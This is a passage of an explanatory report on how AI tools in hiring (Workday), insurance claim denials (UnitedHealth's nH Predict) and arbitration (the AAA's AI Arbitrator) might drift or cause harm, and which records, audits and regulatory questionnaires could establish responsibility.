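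According to Workday, the applicants' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This shows that rejection alone is poor evidence that the AI was involved. But people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly have been rejected wherever they applied, so a better test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded at both kinds of employer. The applicants' evidence has a serious gap. Workday notes that their expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages.

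### Six years of tools, settings and customers

The proposed classes cover three features over six years. Candidate Skills Match belongs to Workday's own recruiting product. The other two, Spotlight and Fetch, came with HiredScore, which Workday acquired in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday stresses that two different companies built the features and trained them on different data.

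In July 2025 Lin ruled that the age collective should include applicants assessed using the HiredScore features. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that she put off considering the differences between the algorithms until a later stage, which the case has now reached.

The table shows why those differences matter. It gives the share of applicants who get an interview at a hypothetical employer that starts without an AI feature, then uses version A, and later moves to version B.

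| Period | Under 40 | 40 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature off | 20% | 16% | 4 points |
| Version A | 20% | 16% | 4 points |
| Version B | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

The four-point gap existed before the employer used the feature, so it must have another cause, such as the recruiters' own bias or a difference in qualifications. If the applicants and jobs stayed similar, the feature's effect is the change in the gap:

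effect = gap with the feature on − gap with the feature off

The feature has no effect in version A but lowers older applicants' interview rate by six percentage points in version B. If 1,000 older applicants went through each version, the feature deprived them of 60 interviews, all under version B. Combining the versions would give an average loss of three points. This would show that the feature had done harm, but would wrongly suggest that it had also harmed the people assessed by version A.

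Even the separate results do not identify the 60 people. Another 100 older applicants got interviews under version B, and 840 would have been turned down anyway. A court could order the vendor to stop using version B based on the group figures, but compensating the right people would require evidence about individual applications.

Proof of drift could therefore hurt the applicants as a group. To sue together, they need to show that they faced the same policy. The more a tool changed between 2020 and 2026, the easier it is for Workday to argue that they faced several policies. But variation does not necessarily defeat the claim. Lin has pointed out that a policy applied across a large organisation usually affects some parts more than others, and that overall statistics can still prove disparate impact. A court can also divide a class into smaller ones, perhaps by feature and version, but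 only if the records show which applicants belong in each.

Mobley's 2024 complaint included one allegation that resembles drift. It claimed that a product called Workday Assessment Connector could detect that an employer disfavoured candidates from a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. If true, the tool's recommendations would change as it learned from each employer. Workday told the court that the product only connects employers to other companies' AI features, but offered no evidence for this at the time. The product is not among the three features that Workday's November brief lists as challenged, and the court has made no finding on whether any tool changed in this way.

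### The records that would settle it

To establish which version affected whom, the applicants would need to trace each application from the software to the employer's decision.

| Record | What it would show | Has the court ordered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employers that switched on the AI features | Where the software could have assessed someone | Yes, for an outside administrator |
| Dates and settings of each feature, by job | Whether it was active for a particular application | No reported order |
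| Version history of each feature | Which model produced the score | No reported order |
| Score for each application, and whether the recruiter saw it | Whether the software could have influenced the decision | Not from Workday, as far as this is customers' applicant data |
| Applicant's age, or a substitute such as graduation year | Whether older people fared worse | Not from Workday, for the same reason |
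| Employer's decision, with its time and author | Whether a person made it and agreed with the software | Not from Workday, for the same reason |
| Workday's bias tests | Whether results differed between groups | No, refused as privileged |
| Workday's own workforce and federal-contractor reports | What Workday may have known about disparities | Yes |

The administrator uses the list of employers to check who can join the collective. HR Dive reported in August 2025 that Lin allowed Workday to send the list to the administrator because publishing its customers' names might harm Workday.

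Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the most important ruling on evidence came on 29 May 2026, when Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, and the company had said that the tests were for legal advice. Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, recommend that companies organise their testing this way. That is sensible for a defendant, but it means that a vendor could have evidence of a harmful change that the people affected never see.

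Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Workday hosts the data, but its contract says each customer owns its own content (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The contract lets Workday release data under a court order, but Beeler held that this did not give Workday legal control of the data, so Workday did not have to produce it. Some employers that received subpoenas had already told the applicants to ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged the parties to work together on a solution.

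Beeler did order Workday to produce reports about its own workforce and its compliance as a federal contractor, because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. The reports may show what Workday knew about disparities, but they are unlikely to show which version of a tool assessed an applicant at another company.

The applicants' lawyers are partly responsible for the missing evidence. They received a customer list from Workday in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any outside company by mid-January, two days before their request for class certification was due. The *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) criticises them for this and questions whether they could adequately represent so many people.

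Lin will hear both of Workday's November requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age collective, its members would have to pursue their claims individually, and each would need records from every employer that turned them down.

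## Insurance claim denials and the new insurance examinations

The Workday applicants need records from hundreds of employers, but one corporate group holds nearly all the records in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group owns both the insurer, UnitedHealthcare, and naviHealth, the company that developed the tool and employs the staff who review cases. If a change in the tool harmed patients, there would be little doubt about who had to answer for it, but it would be harder to find out what had changed. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare refused a rapidly growing share of requests for care after hospital. This is good evidence that outcomes changed for patients, but it does not show that nH Predict changed or caused the refusals.

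### What nH Predict does

The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, so the insurer keeps more money when it pays for less care. Most of the dispute concerns skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation. The insurer decides whether to pay for a stay before the patient is admitted, in prior authorization, and whether to keep paying once the stay has begun, in a continued-stay review.

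The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and other patients and families later joined. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care. They also allege that it knew the tool had a "90% error rate", according to Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026).

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of nH Predict. The tool uses the experience of similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay, how much they will recover and what help they will need at home. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, use these estimates to plan discharges. They can approve care, but only physicians, of whom naviHealth employed about 122,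 can deny it. The company says the physicians do not rely on nH Predict when they deny care.

Even on this account, the tool could affect who loses coverage, because coordinators also use it to help schedule reviews. Suppose physicians wrongly end a patient's coverage in 10% of reviews. The chance of wrongly losing coverage is then 19% for a patient reviewed twice during a stay and 34% for a patient reviewed four times. If a new version of the tool predicted shorter stays and coordinators scheduled reviews earlier and more often, more patients would lose coverage even if physicians were no stricter.

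*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient for whom nH Predict projected a stay of 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth ended coverage on day 17. The physician may have followed the prediction, or the coordinator may have scheduled a review for that date. An accurate forecast would also produce matches like this one, so comparing projected stays with coverage end dates across thousands of patients would not by itself show whether the predictions influenced the decisions. Comparing those patients with similar ones whose coordinators never saw a prediction would help.

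### What appeals reveal about errors

Appeal outcomes are a weak basis for estimating an error rate because few patients appeal. According to recent federal figures summarised in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities. Patients appealed 18% of those denials, and 95% of the appeals succeeded.

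At these rates, 1,000 requests lead to 120 denials, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals. About 98 denials are never appealed, and nobody knows how many of those are wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. KFF also suggests that insurers may reverse some denials to keep them from an independent reviewer, whose disagreement could lower a plan's quality rating. The 95% reversal rate therefore doesn't show what share of all denials were mistaken, though it is a serious warning about them.

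An insurer could also lower its reversal rate without treating most patients better. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The group's stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. But if an insurer took extra care only with those cases, its record on appeal would improve while patients unlikely to appeal were still wrongly denied.

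### The claims that survived

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in every contract. Both rest on documents in which the insurer told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In June he confirmed that the contract claims covered only breaches of those documents.

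The patients can therefore win if they prove that nH Predict took the physicians' place. They don't have to prove that it changed, or even that its predictions were poor. If physicians had still made every decision, the insurer would have kept this promise even if the predictions had drifted badly.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations. The court had not certified a class by then, so the case did not yet cover other members. Three days earlier, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins had let the company amend its answer to add the filed-rate defence, which stops courts from revising prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The defence matters because the patients argue that they overpaid for their insurance.

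### The denial rates from 2019 to 2022

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained figures on prior authorization from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The table shows the share of requests that UnitedHealthcare initially denied. Post-acute facilities include skilled nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions.

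| Requests | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | – | – | 12.6% |
| All types of care | 7.3% | – | – | 7.6% |

The denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold, while the overall rate, the only one available to the public, barely changed. Post-acute facilities account for a small share of all requests, so even a steep rise in their denial rate can have little effect on the overall rate.

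These figures don't match the lawsuit exactly, because they cover decisions made before admission, whereas the physicians' decisions in the named patients' cases concerned continued stays. UnitedHealth Group says that physicians never relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorization. It also says that coordinators have not used the tool in those reviews since May 2023, which implies that they had used it before. A company presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict to determine a patient's "optimal" placement, though UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it suggested that the tool decided admissions.

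The timing also makes it harder to link the rise in denials to nH Predict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which Elkins issued on 9 March, states that the denial rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. naviHealth did begin some reviews for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, but the denial rate rose by only 2.2 percentage points between 2019 and 2020, then by 5.4 and 6.4 points over the next two years. The larger increases coincide with UnitedHealthcare's decision to move post-acute care to naviHealth, which it announced internally in March 2021. That move could have changed the tool, the staff and the procedures at once.

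### Four explanations for the rise

The best evidence that software affected denials concerns a different product. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff had to review. Minutes from that April record faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate". Clinicians still made the denials, but they denied a larger share of requests when they used the model. The company attributed the increase to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If that is right, the model could have made decisions both stricter and more accurate. The subcommittee does not give the size of the increase or show that this model caused the rise in post-acute denials.

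**Changed instructions to staff.** At Humana, another of the three insurers, the denial rate for long-term acute care hospital requests rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. In late 2021 a senior medical director gave two presentations on such requests to far more reviewers than had seen similar presentations in 2020. In one, the director stressed that this care was a "high-cost intervention". The subcommittee found no evidence of how much Humana used automation to deny requests. Training could explain the rise, but Humana had also relaxed some requirements during the pandemic, so part of the rise may have been a return to the usual rules. The subcommittee also cites press reports that UnitedHealthcare managers set reviewers targets for following an algorithm's recommendations.

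**Changed patients.** If more people with mild injuries had requested nursing care, physicians could have denied more requests without becoming stricter. The subcommittee sees no sign of such a change, but its evidence mostly compares Medicare Advantage members with people in traditional Medicare. The relevant comparison is between UnitedHealthcare's own requests in 2019 and 2022. The pandemic also changed who was in hospital during those years. Still, a change in patients is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it would have had to be enormous to produce a ninefold rise.

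**Changed company policy.** CVS, the third insurer, kept its post-acute denial rate fairly stable, but the number of post-acute requests it put through prior authorization grew by 57.5% while its membership grew by about 40%. That is roughly 12% more requests per member and, at a constant denial rate, 12% more denials per member. An analyst who watched only the denial rate would miss this increase. UnitedHealthcare made a similar change when it began requiring authorization for some home health services.

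Comparing denial rates across types of facility could help to separate the effect of nH Predict from other causes. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose for nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, but UnitedHealth Group says that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for the two types of hospital. If that was also true between 2019 and 2022, something else raised denials at the hospitals, and it may have done the same at nursing facilities. A much steeper rise at nursing facilities would suggest that the tool contributed, although the three types of facility started from different denial rates and treat different patients.

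Coordinators stopped using nH Predict in pre-admission reviews in May 2023, which allows another comparison. If the tool had been causing denials in those reviews, denials should have fallen afterwards. An analyst would have to concentrate on the rest of 2023, because new federal rules on these denials followed in 2024.

### How an auditor could divide up the rise

An auditor with the old records could also have physicians decide the same 1,000 requests from 2019 under different conditions. In the illustration below, the first and last rows match UnitedHealthcare's actual denial rates for skilled nursing facilities. The other numbers are invented.

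| Requests from | Tool | Instructions | Denials per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Old | Old | 14 |
| 2019 | New | Old | 34 |
| 2019 | Old | New | 44 |
| 2019 | New | New | 94 |
| 2022 | New | New | 126 |

The new tool alone adds 20 denials and the new instructions alone add 30, but together they add 80. The other 30 occur only when the two are combined, which could happen if the instructions told staff to follow the tool more closely. Those 30 can't be attributed to just one of the changes, because removing either would have prevented them. This matters for responsibility when one company supplies the tool and another writes the instructions, since each could truthfully say that its part alone would have done much less harm.

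The last 32 denials come from differences between the 2019 and 2022 requests. Patients in 2022 may have been less ill, or the company may have begun to require approval for stays that it used to cover automatically. Company policy has no separate row because it affects the other rows through management's decisions about which tool to use, which instructions to approve and which requests need authorization.

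### The records the court ordered

The March 2026 order gives the patients much of the evidence on instructions and policy, but less on the tool.

| Possible cause | Records that would reveal it | What Elkins ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tool | Every version, with its predictions for the same patients | Documents on the tool's design, purpose and use, but not its data, rules or source code |
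| Changed instructions | Training materials, performance targets, pay and discipline | Policies and training for nursing facilities from January 2017; staff evaluations, pay and discipline from November 2017 |
| Changed patients | Diagnosis, age and abilities of each patient | Not part of this ruling; the company had offered claims data and a sample of case files |
| Changed policy | Savings forecasts, coverage criteria and lists of services that need approval | Savings forecasts for post-acute care, but not the medical guidelines behind the tool |

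UnitedHealth argued that nothing from before July 2019 was relevant because it was not yet using nH Predict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed because a change in the company's practices when it adopted the tool could be evidence for the patients. Measuring such a change requires records from before the adoption, just as testing an agent for drift requires its original answers.

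Elkins also ordered the company to hand over documents about how its AI Review Board had overseen nH Predict. But she refused the patients' request for records on the two types of hospital where naviHealth says it does not use the tool, because they had offered no evidence that practices there were relevant to their contract claims. Her reasoning is sound for the contract claims, but the records would have provided a comparison group to help show whether the tool caused the rise.

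Refusing the patients access to the tool's data, rules and source code has a similar effect. They may not need to know how the tool calculated its predictions if they only need to show who made the decisions. But without the old versions they cannot rerun past cases, so they could prove that software replaced physicians and still not know why denials rose.

### The insurance regulators' questionnaire

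State insurance regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), are developing another way to obtain such records. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin that guides insurers on using AI in line with existing laws on matters such as unfair trade practices. Hilton (2025), in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, explains that the bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation.

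To check whether insurers do this, an NAIC working group proposed a questionnaire for examiners in the summer of 2025. It was first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and is now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Examiners can use it when they investigate how an insurer treats customers or whether its finances are sound. Version 5.0 has four parts, called exhibits, and appears in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), the papers for an August 2026 meeting.

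| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models in each area of its business, and an inventory of models with their risk levels |
| B | An account of how it governs AI, including testing, human involvement and outside vendors |
| C | Details of each high-risk model |
| D | The sources of the data its models use, such as medical records, income or driving behaviour |

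The questions closest to drift are in Exhibit C. The insurer gives the model's name, version number, start date and date of last testing. It explains how it tested the model before use and how it monitors performance, such as drift, accuracy and unfair discrimination. It also identifies any outside vendor and states whether it can modify the model itself. It describes in Exhibit B how it tests vendors' systems and how often.

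The supplement defines model drift as narrowly as Wisconsin's bulletin does, so an insurer could truthfully report no drift after a vendor replaced the model with a stricter one.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, addressed this gap when he spoke to the working group in August. He distinguished gradual drift from sudden change caused by a vendor's update, and suggested asking whether the insurer retests the system after each update. He also considered a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if nobody ever changes anything in response to it. When he asks insurers about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop, so he would look for cases in which a reviewer changed the outcome. UnitedHealth's defence also depends on human review, so the same evidence would be useful in assessing it.

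### The twelve-state pilot

Twelve states began testing the questionnaire in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The pilot was due to run through September. Some states added the questions to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them out separately.

The lessons the NAIC published in August are about the questionnaire itself, so they reveal little about how insurers' AI behaves. The revised draft clarifies the difference between an AI system and an AI model, and what counts as a material financial effect. It also makes the request for an inventory explicit and adds questions about whether insurers can explain their models' decisions and how they oversee vendors' models.

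In December 2025, before the pilot began, insurance trade groups complained that it was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, had no fixed duration and could lead to penalties. They wanted participation to be voluntary and the answers to be used only to improve the questionnaire. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, replied that the pilot would be "very instructive" and that regulators would consider changes afterwards. According to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, states could still make participation mandatory, though some assured insurers that they would not use the pilot to enforce compliance.

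In July 2026 the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, asked for narrower definitions and less duplication between states. It also wanted Exhibit D removed and simpler statistical models exempted, including generalized linear models, which estimate an outcome by combining weighted factors in a formula. It argued that these models are transparent and that regulators already understand them.

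The regulators accepted part of this. Version 5.0 lets examiners reuse answers that an insurer has already given to another state and limit their questions to certain types of model. But it keeps Exhibit D and the simpler models, which it describes as able to cause unfair discrimination. This seems right for denials, because a tool that predicts length of stay can be a generalized linear model, and a transparent formula can still lead staff to end care too early.

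Under the August timetable, the public would comment on versions 5.0 and 6.0 before a possible vote on version 7.0 at the NAIC's fall meeting in November. The wording of the questions could therefore change before adoption.

### Whether an examiner could have found the cause

If an examiner had used version 5.0 at an insurer with a tool like nH Predict and a similar rise in denials, the first obstacle would have been how the insurer classified the tool. The supplement separates systems that make decisions from those that suggest them and those that only provide information. UnitedHealth's description of nH Predict fits the third category. Exhibit A counts a model as having a direct effect on consumers only if it makes or suggests decisions, so the insurer could leave such a tool out of that count. Insurers also set their own criteria for high risk, so the tool might never reach Exhibit C.

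An examiner could avoid this problem by requesting the full inventory of models used in prior authorization, which Exhibit A allows. But none of the fifteen items in Exhibit C covers earlier versions of a model, although PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that regulators are looking at change histories. No exhibit requires denial rates by year or by type of care. The insurer's answers would show that it used a predictive tool, when the current version started and who could overrule it, but not why denials rose.

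The questionnaire could still lead an examiner to the cause, because regulators can add questions and follow up on the answers. Four further requests would have covered most of the ground:

1. Monthly numbers of requests and denials for each type of facility, including those where the insurer does not use the tool.
2. A change log for the tool, the staff instructions, the coverage criteria and the list of services that need approval.
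3. The results of running the same stored cases through each version of the tool.
4. Reviewers' performance targets, and how often their decisions differed from the tool's predictions.

The first two would show which changes came just before the rise. The third would show whether the tool's predictions had changed, and the fourth whether staff had begun to follow them more closely. If the insurer had discarded the old versions, the examiner could still narrow down the causes but might not be able to separate the tool's effect from that of the instructions.

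Unlike the patients' lawsuit, an examination need not be limited to breach of contract, so it could cover the data and rules that the court withheld. But under the supplement, insurers' answers stay confidential, so a patient whose care ended too early might never learn what the examiner found.

State examiners may have limited power over Medicare Advantage denials, since the federal government regulates these plans and the Medicare Act overrides many state laws. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that the federal agency that runs Medicare collect denial rates for each type of care and audit insurers whose rates rise sharply. The agency began a pilot to collect more detailed data in 2026 and expects to require it from 2027, according to KFF, but the figures will not be available for several years.

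## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute let a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation founded in 1926, has administered more than eight million cases of arbitration and related procedures. In November 2025 it launched the AI Arbitrator, a system that drafts awards in construction disputes for a human arbitrator to review and sign. The association is both vendor and deployer, since it sells the service and runs the cases. Its rules are good evidence of who is supposed to answer for an AI-drafted decision, but not that the system has drifted or that an update changed anyone's award.

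### From submissions to a signed award

The association built the system with QuantumBlack, part of the consultancy McKinsey. It trained the system on its own construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) gives the size of the training set as more than 1,500 awards, while Law360 (2025) gives it as about 1,400 documents-only cases.

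The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, an interview with its chief information and innovation officer, Diana Didia, explains that engineers write detailed prompts and use retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. The prompts, the stored documents and the underlying model can therefore each change separately.

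Both parties must agree to use the system. They upload their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the four stages the case then goes through.

| Stage | What the AI produces | Who checks it | Do the parties see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summaries of each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The parties | Yes |
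| Case summary | An account of the case, each side's position and the main issues, with a timeline | The parties comment, and the arbitrator reads their comments | Yes |
| Key issues | An analysis of each issue | The arbitrator | No |
| Award | A draft with brief reasons, damages and costs | The arbitrator, who can approve, edit or rewrite it | Only the signed version |

The parties can correct the system if it misreads an invoice, but not if it reads the invoice properly and gives it too little weight, because the weighing happens in the two stages they do not see.

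The association's accounts differ on how much the AI decides. Its product page describes the AI as mainly "an analytical and summarizing tool". Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", and Didia says that the AI proposes outcomes. The rules describe the arrangement more accurately, since an arbitrator who receives a complete draft already knows which party the AI's draft favours.

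The AI also selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster. A change in how it selects arbitrators could alter results even if its drafts stayed the same, for example by sending more cases to arbitrators who rarely edit the drafts.

### Promised savings and actual cases

The association claims that the system resolves cases 20–25% faster and costs 35–45% less. The association had already published similar figures from "early testing" in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* on 13 October 2025, three weeks before the launch. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The original figures therefore cannot have come from live awards. The product page now attributes similar savings to "early results" but does not give the number of cases.

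The association gave Akin Gump a more ambitious projection, that a typical case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40 to 50%. This projection also depends on the parties filing early. Under the rules, the respondent has ten business days to agree to the process, and the two main submissions and the claimant's reply can take another ten each. If both sides use all their time, eight weeks pass before they comment on the case summary.

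The association has since opened the system to commercial disputes, which takes it beyond the construction awards it was trained on. Law360 had warned that suitable training records would be harder to find in other fields. According to the American Arbitration Association's July 2026 *Release Notes*, the system handled only claims for money and could not issue binding awards in California. The product page still gives no count of cases or awards, so outsiders cannot tell how much the expansion has increased the system's use.

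### How drift would appear in an award

Suppose a subcontractor claims $48,000 for extra work. The contract required written notice within seven days, and the subcontractor sent none. Emails show that the contractor's site manager knew about the work and told the crew to continue. An arbitrator could reasonably enforce the notice clause or decide that the contractor had given up the right to rely on it. The system drafts an award for the subcontractor in May, then drafts one for the contractor from the same documents in September, after an update.

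The parties to a single case would not detect the change, because they see only one award. If the new version generally enforces notice clauses more strictly, subcontractors will lose more often, because they are the ones claiming for extra work. A subcontractor with one case could not see that pattern, though a large contractor with dozens might.

The arbitrator could also favour one side from the start. Best Lawyers asks which cases the association used for training and who won them. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that a system trained on past awards could reproduce their assumptions about liability and damages. This bias would not be drift, and comparing two versions of the system would not reveal it if both had learned from the same awards.

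Some variation will occur without any update, and in a legal dispute small inconsistencies can add up. Suppose a case turns on five issues, and the system gives the same answer to each issue 97% of the time when someone runs it again. If the issues are independent, the chance that all five answers stay the same is:

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

So in about 14% of cases, at least one finding would change on a second run. Some of those changes would reverse the result and others would only alter the amount. The parties receive the result of only one run, so they cannot tell whether their case is one of these.

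### Testing and version control

Didia says that organisations must revalidate their systems when the underlying models change, and that many do not know which models their tools use. The American Arbitration Association scores performance continuously, monitors for degradation and sends problems to the responsible teams. *AI Arbitrator* (2026), the association's note on guardrails, adds that the association evaluates the system for reliability and bias. These are the right commitments, but neither account gives a test result, an error rate or the size of change that would stop a release.

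The July release notes list new features and repaired defects but do not name the underlying model or mention changes to its prompts. Two of the repaired defects could have affected an award without any change in the model. One allowed the system to use its analysis of an issue before that analysis was complete. The other allowed arbitrators to move on to the amounts before giving the required feedback on key issues. The notes do not show whether these defects affected a live case or only appeared in testing.

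The association also listed problems it had not yet fixed. The analysis of key issues sometimes failed to appear, and a page could wrongly show that the claimant had submitted no position statement. The association invited users who had these problems to contact it so it could confirm that the arbitrator had all the relevant information. This relies on the parties noticing the problems, but they never see the analysis of key issues.

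The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* page explains that the rules in force on the day of filing govern the whole case, and that the association keeps older rules in a public archive. The rules do not fix the version of the AI in the same way. If the association updated the system partway through a case, one version could summarise the claims and another could draft the award. Printing a version number on each award would take almost no effort, and it would help the association find the affected cases if it later discovered a fault.

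### Replaying closed disputes

The association could check for drift by running closed disputes through the old and new versions of the arbitrator. It would need to save the parties' comments as well as their documents, because both shape the case the arbitrator receives. It should exclude disputes whose awards were used in training. A model that has learned the original result may repeat it, which would hide a change in how it handles unfamiliar disputes.

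The table gives invented results for 200 disputes between subcontractors and contractors.

| Comparison | Winner changed | From subcontractor to contractor | From contractor to subcontractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, run twice | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| New version, run twice | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Old version against new | 22 | 15 | 7 |

When either version is run twice on the same disputes, it decides eight or nine of them differently. The 22 changes between versions are too many to be ordinary variation, so the association could conclude that the update had changed individual awards. The evidence that the update favoured contractors is weaker. If it favoured neither side, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 would still happen about 13% of the time. The association would need more disputes to establish whether the update favoured contractors.

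When the winner changes in 11% of disputes, it would take about 960 disputes to reliably detect a net shift of three percentage points. The association has enough closed construction cases for this only if it kept many of them out of training and can use them.

Counting winners would also miss a subcontractor who still wins but receives $30,000 instead of $48,000, so the replay should record the share of the claim awarded. A changed result is not necessarily worse, so experienced arbitrators could read the 22 disputes without knowing which version produced which draft, then say which result they consider better supported. They would probably disagree about some of the disputes, which would also be useful to know.

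Only the association can do this properly, because it holds the confidential files, but it could publish the totals. Outsiders have a cruder option in the Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched that March. The simulator gives one party a simulated decision using the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. A construction company could submit the same file several times each quarter and check whether the decisions change. But the simulator receives only one side's documents and involves no human arbitrator, so a stable result would not rule out a shift in contested cases.

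### How much a human signature protects

The association holds the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes. How well this works depends on how many faulty drafts the system produces, e, and the share of them that arbitrators correct, c:

faulty awards = e × (1 − c)

The numbers below are illustrative.

| Situation | Faulty drafts per 100 | Share corrected | Faulty awards per 100 |
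|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Better model, same scrutiny | 5 | 60% | 2 |
| Better model, less scrutiny | 5 | 20% | 4 |
| Later update brings back the old error rate | 10 | 20% | 8 |

A better model does not benefit the parties if arbitrators respond by checking its drafts less. If a later update makes the drafts worse, the parties are worse off than they were at launch.

Arbitrators will probably come to scrutinise the AI somewhat less. Gorer cites behavioural research on automation bias and fears that arbitrators could become reviewers of the AI's conclusions. A survey in the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. This may be because people who trust AI are more willing to use it. But if experience does build trust,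 arbitrators will carry the confidence they gained from an old version over to a new one.

Evidence from other fields shows that machine recommendations can change professionals' decisions. Clinicians at UnitedHealthcare denied a larger share of requests when they used a sorting model. In micro1's randomised experiment, recruiters who saw AI reports shortlisted candidates who did better in the next interview, so deference can improve decisions when the recommendation is good. Neither case involved arbitrators or measured how often people caught a planted error, which the association would need to know.

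Time and money also limit the review. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The claimant pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay. At a hypothetical rate of $400 an hour, the entire fee would buy about six hours of an arbitrator's time. That may be enough for a simple dispute over an unpaid invoice. In *The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator* (2025), HSF Kramer doubts that arbitrators can check the drafts thoroughly and still deliver the promised savings.

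Drift is especially hard for an arbitrator to catch. A careful arbitrator will notice a cited case that does not exist or damages that do not add up. But in the $48,000 dispute, both drafts would be well reasoned, and an arbitrator who saw only one would have little reason to object. Requiring an arbitrator's signature therefore protects the parties much better against blunders than against a gradual change in how strictly the system interprets contracts.

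The association could test how closely its arbitrators check the AI's work by giving them practice cases with planted errors. It could also ask them to record a provisional decision in a random sample of live cases before they see the AI's analysis, then compare the results with those in other cases. Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators* points out that parties would want to know how often human review confirms or overturns the AI's decision. However, a falling rate of corrections could mean either better drafts or less attentive arbitrators.

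### The award a Quebec court annulled

On 22 April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a healthcare dispute in which the arbitrator had dismissed the claims as out of time. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that an AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award, and describes the ruling as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The arbitrator had used the tool on his own initiative, and the case did not involve the American Arbitration Association's system.

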